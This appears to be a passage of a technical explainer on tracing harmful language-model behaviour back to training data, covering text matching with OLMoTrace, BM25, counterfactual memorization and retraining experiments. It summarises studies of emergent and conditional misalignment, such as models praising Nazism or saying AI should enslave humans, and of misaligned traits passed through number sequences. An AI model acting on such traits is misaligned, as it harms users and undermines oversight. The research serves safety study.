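# Does lexical overlap with training text show where a harmful behavior came from?

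## What it means for a behavior to come from training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine learning model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, want to do this when a model produces a false statement, copyrighted text or harmful advice, so that they can find the training text responsible and perhaps delete it. Investigators use four methods. They search the training data for the words the model produced. They compute influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics that estimates how much each example affected a result. They compute scores that use some of the same quantities but take less computation. They also remove examples, train the model again and see what changes.

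"The behavior came from this document" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and these methods do not all test the same one.

### A sentence on a web page

Suppose a man whose blood pressure has come down to normal asks a chat model whether he still needs his tablets. The model replies, in part, "Once your readings are normal, your body no longer needs the medication." This advice is dangerous because the tablets may well be the reason his readings are normal. An investigator searches the training data for the sentence and finds it, word for word, in text from a wellness blog.

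*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks a model's reply against 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds and highlights long or unusual phrases that also occur in them. The tool comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that publishes its models together with their training data.

The investigator now knows that the sentence was in the training data. The match doesn't establish that the blog taught the model the advice, though most people would conclude that it did. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a retrieved document as a cause of the output. People still act on matches. Jiacheng Liu told VentureBeat that the tool had led Ai2 to discover bad examples in the later training data of its OLMo 2 models.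 This is a sensible use of a search as long as somebody then reads the documents it finds.

GeekWire also reported two possible explanations for how language models answer 36 + 59. The AI company Anthropic had traced its model's answer to a complex internal computation. Ai2 found the sum and its answer, 95, several times in its own training data, which raised the possibility that models just repeat it. The match cannot settle the question, because a model would output 95 whether it added the numbers or had memorized the sum, and because Ai2 had searched its own data, not Anthropic's. Sums that never occur in the tested model's training data would make a better test.

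### How text changes a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the adjusting. For a training example *z* with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the loss is

L(*z*, θ) = − Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ given the tokens before it; θ)

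where θ stands for all the parameters. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(*z*, θ)

Here η is the step size. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples. The wellness blog contributed one small update of this kind among billions. The final parameters contain no record of which page caused which change, so an investigator has to infer it.

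Training also runs in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a recent family of Ai2 models. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and scientific papers, and gives the model its general knowledge and command of language. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a further short stage trains the model to handle long documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

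In post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training, done here with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and makes the preferred kind more likely relative to the rejected kind. In reinforcement learning, the model has no example response to imitate. It writes its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports roughly 2.3 million SFT examples and 200,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3.

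Post-training data accounts for only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or about one in 2,900, in the corpus that Liu and colleagues index for the largest OLMo 2 model. Other things being equal, a search of the whole corpus will land on a pretraining page because nearly all the text is there. But the examples that taught the model how to respond to a patient's question may be in the 0.03% that comes from post-training.

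The source of a behavior may not be text at all. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A search of the SFT data for one model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing those words. But OpenAI traced the habit to a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score outputs with creature words above outputs without them. By OpenAI's account, the model then mentioned goblins more often, some of its outputs became fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuning strengthened the habit. The matching text was therefore partly a result of the habit. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words, so its account does not separate the effects of the two changes.

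### One reply and a rate

OpenAI found the goblin pattern by counting, because a single "little goblin" in an answer revealed nothing. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI looked into its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out.

Chat models usually sample each token according to its probability, so the man with the tablets could ask again and get sound advice. A behavior is a tendency across many such outputs, which researchers measure as a rate over many prompts and sampled answers. B(*D*) denotes the share of answers that are harmful when a model trained on data *D* responds to a fixed set of prompts.

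In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled its answers. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which a model shows broad harmful behavior after training on narrowly harmful examples.

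How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the prompts as much as on the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a GPT-4o model with emergent misalignment and fine-tuned it further on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. Its misaligned answers to the eight standard questions fell to almost zero, but when a system prompt about coding was added, two of the questions again produced substantial misalignment. Testing only the standard questions would have missed this.

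In the blood-pressure case, the investigator has a source for one sentence, but the developer wants fewer harmful answers to questions about medication in general. The next harmful answer will use different words, which may match another page or no page.

### Five meanings of "it came from this document"

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which compares an output with a source, from contributive attribution, which concerns how the model would differ if it had trained without that source. The distinction is useful but a little coarse for tracing harmful behavior, which requires separating five claims.

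A behavior can come from training data in the sense that a document contains the same words the model produced. Worledge and colleagues define this as a score of 1 if the passage exists word for word in the source and 0 if not. The score doesn't depend on the model, so it would be the same if a different model or a person had written the passage. It also doesn't depend on what the document teaches. Suppose the passage tells people to stop taking their tablets, and the wellness blog that contains it belongs to a nurse who quotes it as a myth and begs readers to keep taking them. The words would still match. Matches can also lead to seemingly unrelated documents. When a writer for The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* asked about Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary, one highlighted phrase led to a document involving the Soviet Union.

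A document has the *same content* as a model's reply if it states or illustrates the same thing, in whatever words. For example, a man in the training data recounts how he threw away his pills after a good reading and felt wonderful, but his story shares no phrase with the model's reply. If there are ten thousand such stories, removing his would change nothing, and adding it to cleaner data would not make a model give the advice either.

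*Necessity.* Removing the document would weaken the behavior. For a set of documents *S*, the removal effect is

B(*D*) − B(*D* without *S*)

and necessity, in the graded sense that matters here, means that this number is clearly above zero. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe the version for a single example, leave-one-out retraining, as the standard measure of an example's importance. Imagine a large collection of forum threads in which strangers answer each other's questions with total confidence and never suggest asking an expert. The threads are about car repair. Without them the model hedges more and sends more patients back to their doctors, so the harmful rate falls. But the threads contain neither the sentence nor the idea, and they could not have produced the advice alone, because the false belief about tablets came from other pages in the same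 pretraining run.

A word-for-word match between a model's output and a training passage doesn't guarantee that the model needed that passage to produce the output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from their first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages, mostly because of near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and predictable patterns.

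It also matters what counts as weakening a behavior. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the loss on an output from a change in what the output means. If a model answers that the Moon is 3,475 kilometers across, but would answer 3,475,000 meters without a particular source, that source affected the wording and not the fact. Similarly, deleting the wellness blog could make the original sentence less probable while the model still gives the patient the same bad advice in different words.

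A document is *sufficient* for a behavior if adding it would produce the behavior. To test this, we now start from data *D*₀ that does not yield the behavior and check whether B(*D*₀ with *S*) is clearly higher than B(*D*₀). Betley and colleagues' 6,000 coding examples pass this test for GPT-4o, although they contain none of the opinions the model went on to express. In a control experiment, the user's requests explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, and the same code did not have that effect. The responses in the two datasets were identical and only the context differed, so a search restricted to the responses could not distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

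Training data can be sufficient to produce a behavior without looking like language. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, filtered out 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. About 10% of the copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. In the invented case, a file of digits written by a model with bad views on medication could be enough to pass those views on. If the training data held two such files, each sufficient on its own, removing only one might not change the behavior.

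*Elicitation.* The document brings out something that the model learned earlier. For example, a set of preference pairs about cooking, taxes and travel, with no mention of medicine, might favor blunt answers over ones that recommend a professional. After training on them, the model also stops deferring to doctors and gives the bad pill advice it learned in pretraining. The pairs are not sufficient by themselves, because a model whose pretraining data lacked the bad advice would become blunt and correct. They are not necessary either if another batch of pairs encourages the same bluntness. Something similar happens in practice. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs whose preferred response complied. Unlike the pairs in the example, those pairs did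 concern harmful requests, but what the model then wrote could still draw on knowledge from pretraining.

Emergent misalignment may also be elicitation. Betley and colleagues cite follow-up work that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside a model that training on insecure code strengthens and that then becomes active on unrelated questions. They also produced the effect in a base model, so whatever the code brings out does not depend on post-training. Neither result identifies the pretraining text responsible. A direct test would apply the same fine-tuning data to two models that differ only in whether their earlier data contained the suspect material. Comparing two unrelated models would not isolate the effect of that material, because Cloud and colleagues' number sequences also fail to work across most pairs of different models, which they attribute to different starting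 parameters. In their small demonstration, a network with no earlier knowledge of digits learned to recognize handwritten ones by imitating a teacher's irrelevant outputs on random inputs, as long as the two networks had matching starting parameters.

### Which method bears on which claim

| Method | What the investigator obtains | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | Documents that share phrases or rare words with an output | Same words; a hint of same content |
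| Influence functions | An estimate of how a measured behavior would change if an example counted slightly more or less | Necessity or sufficiency, estimated for small changes |
| Gradient similarity and related scores | A ranking of examples by how far they push the model toward the behavior | Necessity or sufficiency, as a ranking to test |
| Retraining | The measured rate after training without, or with, chosen examples | Necessity when removing; sufficiency when adding |

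No row is devoted to elicitation. It takes a comparison between models that differ in their earlier training, whichever method picks the examples.

*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) credits Judea Pearl with expressing necessity and sufficiency as probabilities in 1999, and distinguishes the "effects of causes" from the "causes of effects". Retraining a model without certain documents measures an effect of a cause, because it shows how much the rate of the behavior changes. The investigator with the blog page is working backward from an effect, which may not have a short list of causes. *LMD3* (2024) points out that attribution research usually assumes that a small set of examples is responsible for a given behavior. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) supports this assumption only in part. It estimates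 that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence on a typical output, but that any single passage contributes very little. A single web page will therefore usually not have been necessary, so it is more useful to ask about sets of documents.

*MAGIC* (2025) treats attribution as predicting how a model will behave if it is trained on a given set of data. This gives a standard for judging attribution methods, because retraining can show whether a prediction is wrong. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies the idea to emergent misalignment by scoring and ranking every fine-tuning example, then retraining on filtered data to test the ranking. A text match alone doesn't predict how a retrained model will behave, but it can be tested the same way if it is used to choose which examples to remove.

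## How text matching works and what a match shows

A search for the model's sentence about blood-pressure tablets returns a ranked list of documents. The top document's value as evidence depends partly on how the search picked it. OLMoTrace, the Ai2 tool, picks documents in five steps.

### From a reply to a ranked list

The tool first looks for maximal matching spans. A matching span is a run of consecutive tokens from the reply (an n-gram of any length) that occurs word for word in the training data. It can't begin or end partway through a word, and it can't continue past a period or a line break. It is maximal if it isn't part of a longer matching span. The whole tablet sentence occurs in the wellness blog, so the tool keeps the sentence and drops the shorter phrases inside it, such as "your body no longer needs".

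Most of the spans in a typical reply are dull, because phrases like "it is important to" occur everywhere. OLMoTrace therefore gives each span a unigram probability, which is the product of how frequent its tokens are in the training data:

P(span) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ)

A low value means the span is long or contains rare words. The tool keeps the spans with the lowest values, and the number it keeps is 5% of the reply's token count. Replies in Liu and colleagues' speed test averaged 458 tokens, and for a reply of that length the tool keeps 23 spans. Because it has no absolute threshold, the tool highlights spans even in a completely ordinary reply.

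For each of these spans, the tool retrieves up to ten passages from the training data, chosen at random if the span occurs more than ten times. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight and groups passages from the same document into one entry. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula.

### Finding a phrase in 4.6 trillion tokens

Reading through the whole corpus for every phrase would be impractical, so OLMoTrace uses the search engine described in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). The engine relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

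The string *aabaca* has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca* and *ca*. The suffix array stores only their starting positions, which are 6, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Suffixes that begin with the same letters sit next to each other, so the engine can count the letter *a* by finding the first and last suffixes that begin with it. These are first and fourth in the list, so the count is four. The engine finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes only about 40 steps for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

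The same list gives the longest match for a phrase that doesn't occur in full. The string *abc* is not in *aabaca*, but it would fall between *abaca* and *aca* in the list. It shares its first two letters with *abaca* and only its first with *aca*, so the longest match is *ab*. OLMoTrace does one such lookup from every token in the reply, in parallel, and then removes any span that lies inside another.

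At 7 bytes per token, an index of 4.6 trillion tokens takes up about 32 terabytes, which Ai2 keeps on disk. Searching takes an average of about 4.5 seconds per reply, measured over 98 conversations on a machine without graphics processors.

### How BM25 ranks the results

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) set out the theory behind BM25 in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*. The usual formula, as given in *Large-scale Evaluation of Transformer-based Article Encoders on the Task of Citation Recommendation* (2022), scores a document *D* against a query *Q* by adding up a contribution from each query word *q*:

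score(*Q*, *D*) = Σ IDF(*q*) · *f*(*q*, *D*) · (*k*₁ + 1) / [ *f*(*q*, *D*) + *k*₁ · (1 − *b* + *b* · |*D*| / avgdl) ]

IDF(*q*) = ln( 1 + (*N* − *n*(*q*) + 0.5) / (*n*(*q*) + 0.5) )

Here *f*(*q*, *D*) is the number of times the word *q* occurs in the document *D*, |*D*| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average document length. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *n*(*q*) is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 200 documents, a word found in all of them has an IDF of 0.0025, and a word found in five has an IDF of 3.6.

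The constant *k*₁ controls how much repetition counts. With *k*₁ at 1.5, ten occurrences in a document of average length count about 2.2 times as much as one. The constant *b*, often 0.75, controls the penalty for length. With these values, a single occurrence in a document twice the average length counts about 0.7 times as much as one in an average document.

To rank the retrieved documents, OLMoTrace uses the user's prompt and the model's reply together as the query, and the retrieved documents as the collection. So if 180 of 200 retrieved documents mention "medication", the word has an IDF of only 0.11 and hardly affects the ranking, even if it is rare in the training data as a whole.

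BM25 also ignores word order. A page that recommends stopping the tablets and the nurse's page that quotes the same advice as a myth would get similar scores if they used similar words.

A document that shares no exact span with the reply never reaches this step, even if it has many of the same rare words. Ranking the entire corpus with BM25 would avoid this problem, but it is slow and requires a lot of storage. Deshpande and Sundararaman (2026), in *Hierarchical BM25*, put the index for one billion documents at about 400 gigabytes, with 4 to 12 seconds per query if the index stays on disk, and OLMoTrace covers more than three times as many documents.

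Liu and colleagues had the retrieved documents rated from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for a direct match with what the user was asking about. Under an early version of the settings, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90. The team then tuned the settings using ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which correlated at 0.73 with the expert's. With the final settings, GPT-4o gave first documents an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. It judged 55.1% of the top five relevant, which means nearly half were off topic or too general. Switching from selecting spans by length to selecting them by rarity raised the share of relevant first documents from 57.1% to 64.3%.

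These ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic. The nurse's page would deserve a 3.

### Matches that happen by chance

Imagine that someone wrote the training data by drawing each token at random according to its frequency. The expected number of times a given span would occur is then simply the number of tokens multiplied by the span's unigram probability. Four tokens that each make up a thousandth of the text give a probability of 10⁻¹², and

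4.6 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 4.6

A span expected to turn up four or five times by chance has about a 99% chance of occurring at least once, so finding it would not be evidence of a connection. A span of ten tokens that each make up a hundredth of the text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ at any given position and an expected count of 0.000000046, or about one chance in 22 million of occurring. Finding that span looks like strong evidence of a connection.

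Unigram probability multiplies the frequencies of a phrase's words as if they were independent, so it badly underestimates how common stock phrases are. With plausible frequencies for its six words, "at the end of the day" has a unigram probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate it would probably never occur in 4.6 trillion tokens, yet the phrase is common. Disclaimers, legal boilerplate and standard medical warnings are long and also score as extremely rare, even though they occur all over the web. OLMoTrace's filter removes short common phrases, but it can leave these in.

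A better baseline is text whose author can't have copied from the corpus. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing corpus documents that overlapped heavily with the human-written ones. At a typical point in a document, the preceding six tokens appeared as a sequence somewhere in the corpus. OLMoTrace searches about 13 times as much text, so it should find longer matches in original writing.

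Sometimes a complete sentence matches by coincidence. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched web text for questions from tests used to evaluate language models. One question, "Where do you buy vegetables?", appeared in a dialogue about whether someone named Suu would be late.

### How much a match should count

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It compares how probable the match is if the document contributed to the output with how probable it is if the document played no part:

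odds after the match = odds before × P(match if it contributed) / P(match if it did not)

Suppose the tablet sentence is a common piece of bad advice, and the model would write it in 10 of every 1,000 relevant answers if the blog had contributed and in 9 if it hadn't. The ratio is 10/9, or about 1.1. An investigator who gave the blog a 9% chance of having contributed should raise that only to 10% after finding a word-for-word match.

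If the model would have written the sentence only once in 1,000 answers without the blog, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises from 9% to 50%.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. Half of the passages came from its training data and half from articles dated after the training cutoff. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, against a baseline of 1.84% for the others, a ratio of about 4. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, a ratio of more than 18. The true ratio is probably higher, because the only "unseen" passage that the model completed turned out to have been in the training data.

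Longer matches are thus much stronger evidence that the model trained on a passage, but the investigator already knows that the blog is in the training data. These ratios don't identify which document taught the model the words. If 500 pages contain the sentence, the match is equally good evidence for each of them, and the ten that OLMoTrace displays are a random sample.

Liu and colleagues justify their method with the working assumption that training examples which overlap with an output are likely to have influenced it. They also warn against reading matches as causes, which is compatible with the assumption if it is only a reason to look at a document. Their evaluation tests relevance and speed but not this assumption. Experiments that compare BM25 with causal measures give the assumption little support.

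### What exact matching does well

Text matching works best for checking whether some text is in the data. The obvious use is detecting test contamination, because a model that has trained on a test's questions may get an inflated score. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text with a compressed relative of the suffix array, which takes up 44% as much space as the text. They split each test question, or in reading tests the passage that the questions are about, into overlapping 50-character pieces. They counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in a corpus.

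Text matching found 40.1% of the sampled passages from the reading test SQuAD and 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, in DCLM-baseline, a corpus made for training language models. The correct answer appeared alongside the question in the same form in 82.6% of the contaminated cases. Only about 1% were accidental matches. A developer has good reason to distrust a test whose answers are in the training data, whether or not the model learned them, so no causal claim is necessary here.

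Matching can also show that a model has memorized a text, if the passages are long and there is a fair baseline. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would continue each part of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. They compared the results with those for a book the same author published after the model's training cutoff. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than anything in the newer one, so predictability alone doesn't explain them. But only 12.3% of the older book would likely appear within 100,000 attempts, so an investigator who only searched the model's outputs would miss most of what it had memorized.

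The third good use is finding candidate sources. *DebugLM* (2026) reports a test that used BM25 to trace a model's answers to the dataset they came from. BM25 correctly traced 96% of answers from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests, but only 15% from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and none from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap that rewards words in the same order, scored 96%, 81% and 100%. Word overlap may therefore contain plenty of information that one formula does not use. The test measures how well these methods locate text, but not what removing a dataset would do.

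### What it misses

An exact search can't find a paraphrase, such as the story of the man who threw away his pills after a good reading, or a translation, such as a Spanish version of the wellness blog. *TRACEALIGN* (2025), which uses a suffix array to trace harmful outputs to training text, acknowledges that it may miss reworded passages. It also warns that scores based on word frequency can flag rare but harmless phrases, such as "lithium carbonate titration curve".

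The problem is clear in computer code, where a programmer or a model can rename every variable without changing what a program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) cut fragments from real programs, renamed some of the recurring words in them, and searched for the originals among 100,000 pieces of code. They compared OLMoTrace with their own system, HybridSourceTracker, which first uses a neural network to find 100 similar pieces of code, then ranks these by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

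The score is the mean reciprocal rank, given here as a percentage. Each search gets 1 if the true source ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and these values are averaged across searches.

| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which seldom contain a renamed word. In longer fragments, each new name splits what would have been one long match into pieces that many unrelated programs share. The comparison is a little unfair to OLMoTrace, because HybridSourceTracker's scores come from runs that applied the renaming step to only half of the fragments. That can't explain the 45-point gap at 60 tokens, because raising the chance of renaming each eligible word from 10% to 60% lowered HybridSourceTracker's score by only 4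 points on average.

The fragments came from existing programs, so the correct source of each one was known. Gurioli and colleagues point out that finding a similar program does not show that a model memorized it. A better search produces a better list of candidate sources, but the investigator still has to find out whether any of them influenced the model.

### Counterfactual memorization

The missing comparison is with a model that never trained on the document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a score for a document *x* as

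mem(*x*) = E[ M(A(*S*), *x*) given *x* in *S* ] − E[ M(A(*S*), *x*) given *x* not in *S* ]

*S* is a random part of the training data, A(*S*) is the model trained on it, and M is the share of the document's tokens that this model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. E is the average over many random parts and training runs. If models that trained on the blog predict 80% of its tokens correctly and models that didn't predict 78%, the blog's score is only 0.02, because models predict its tokens nearly as well without training on it.

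Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of about two million documents. Each model received a random quarter of the documents in its collection, so for any one document about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. This let them use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection. Training a separate pair of models for every document would have taken an impractical amount of compute, and random variation between training runs would have obscured the effect of one document.

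A press release written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. News reports of specific events often scored in the middle, such as one about a student's suspension at 0.28. Two automatically generated notices about stock options, nearly identical except for the company and the figures, scored 0.04. A text search would easily have matched those notices, since there were so many like them.

Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Measures based on text overlap rise with duplication, because models reproduce repeated text more often. If the wellness blog existed in ten copies, each would probably score close to zero, because 92% of the models trained without one copy would have trained on at least one of the others. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that deleting all ten copies would make a difference.

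Most documents score near zero even without such copies. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) reports this for every language it covers. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter score that compares how well a model does on a text with the best it could have done at any point in training without that text.

Nobody trains hundreds of large models for this purpose, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained on different random halves of the data, gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) avoids retraining by dividing the probability of a continuation after its original opening by its average probability after other openings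 from the training data. For example, "John Doe" may be a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also likely after many other openings. By this test, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods counted as memorized looked like common text. The ratio is only a rough guide to the counterfactual score, with a correlation of 0.71 on 50 passages for which the team retrained small models.

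All these scores measure how well a model predicts the document itself, but the investigator cares about what the model tells patients. Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document changed the model's prediction of a different one. Most documents had almost no effect on a typical new text. The strongest effects were between nearly identical documents, such as the same news report on two websites, which gives some support for using text overlap as a first guess. But the models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and the researchers suspected that more capable models would show strong effects between documents that share meaning but no wording.

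## Removing data and training again

To find out whether the wellness blog affects advice to patients, a developer can compare models trained with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did, but measure the advice. With the randomness of training included, the removal effect of a set of examples *S* becomes

R(*S*) = E[ B(*D*; ξ) ] − E[ B(*D* without *S*; ξ) ]

B is still the share of harmful answers, and ξ stands for everything random in training, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. E is the average over many training runs. If models trained on all the data give harmful answers 45% of the time on average, and models trained without the blog do so 40% of the time, the blog's removal effect is 5 percentage points.

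The formula needs an average because training twice on identical data produces two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the data. Comparing two averages can miss changes in that distribution. In one of the paper's small regression tasks, leaving out a certain data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, the average rate of harmful answers is 20% if every run has a rate of 20%, or if half the runs have a rate of 0% and the rest 40%. This difference matters to a developer who will release only one of those models, so the individual runs are worth reporting.

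Retraining a model without the data in question is the standard test of causal claims about that data because it makes the change that the claims describe. Influence functions and similar scores rely on assumptions about the model to predict the result of that change. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that retraining needs no such assumptions.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues against using leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard, partly because an example's effect depends on the state of the model when training reaches that example. This is a good reason not to treat leave-one-out scores from a single run as each example's share in causing the behavior. The objection is weaker when the effect of removing *S* is averaged over many data orders, which shows what happens if the developer trains without *S*.

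### Which model the claim describes

The effect of removing data holds for a particular starting model, dataset, training procedure and set of prompts. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) stress in *Datamodels* that such results describe a class of models rather than a specific model. The model that gave the patient bad advice came from a single training run, which may have been atypical by chance.

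It also matters where retraining starts. Rohit and Laird distinguish a cold start, which uses random parameters, from a warm start, which uses the parameters that the original training produced. A warm start is a poor test of removal because the model has already trained on *S*. If *S* is part of the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the checkpoint saved just before fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining again. If *S* is a page from the pretraining data, the developer has to pretrain again. The developer also has to rerun any later stages, such as preference training, or the result applies only to an intermediate model that nobody uses.

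Findings about which examples matter carry over to other models only in part. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from several families on bad advice about careers, cars and education, and estimated how much each example contributed to emergent misalignment. Estimates from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the career and education advice. When the researchers retrained Olmo 3 without the examples selected using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than when they used Olmo 3's own scores.

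### Designing the experiment

Paulo and colleagues' main experiment has most of what a sound design needs. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed the 20% with the highest influence scores and trained again. The rate of misaligned answers fell from about 45% to 40%. Removing a random 20% instead barely changed the rate.

The random removal matters because any deletion leaves the model with less data. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), a study of face recognition, also compares removing duplicate photos with removing an equal number of random ones. For the wellness blog, the conclusion depends on where the random pages come from. Removing random pages from the whole corpus would show whether the blog matters more than typical text, and removing random health pages would show whether it matters more than other health writing.

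Deleting data also shortens training unless the developer compensates. With 5,900 examples in batches of 16, one pass takes 369 steps, but after a 20% cut it takes only 295. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to make up the difference and got almost the same results. Repeating examples also changes the training data, so it makes sense to run the experiment both with and without repetition.

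An investigator should choose *S* before looking at any retraining results. If 20 candidate sets all have no effect and each comparison has a standard error of 2 points, the best result will typically appear to be a reduction of almost 4 points in the harmful rate, purely by chance. An investigator who picks a set because it did well needs to test it again with new seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

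The effect can grow with the amount of data removed. *LoRIF* (2026), which tests a compressed form of influence function on a 124-million-parameter language model, removed the training passages with the highest scores for a given text and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text worse. Removing 128 of about 233,000 passages raised perplexity by 0.9, removing 1% raised it by 2.9, and removing 25% raised it by 13.1. Some of that increase came from the shorter training. But removing the 25% with the lowest scores, which shortened training equally, lowered perplexity by 4.2, so the number of training steps can't explain the difference between the two results.

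The prompts for the final test should differ from the ones that helped to choose *S*. Otherwise the removal may affect only the answers to those prompts. Paulo and colleagues sorted their prompts into three categories, including safety and everyday advice, and found that scores based on one category also picked out examples that mattered for the others.

A drop in the harmful rate also doesn't count as success if the model got worse at everything, since a model that answers every question with gibberish never gives harmful advice. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores, the rate of bad answers fell from about 95% to just under 80% even on the subject of the training data. Part of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore have come from how well the models learned the narrow task.

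### How many runs it takes to tell 45% from 40%

Paulo and colleagues asked each model 44 questions ten times, which gives 440 answers per run. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and ratings below 3 counted as misaligned. If a model's true rate is 45%, the standard error from sampling 440 answers is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 440) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

The standard error of the difference between two such models is 3.3 points. A measured difference of 5 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so a single run per condition can't distinguish 45% from 40%.

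This calculation also leaves out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, to see how far results move when nothing of interest has changed. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the variance of one run's measured rate is

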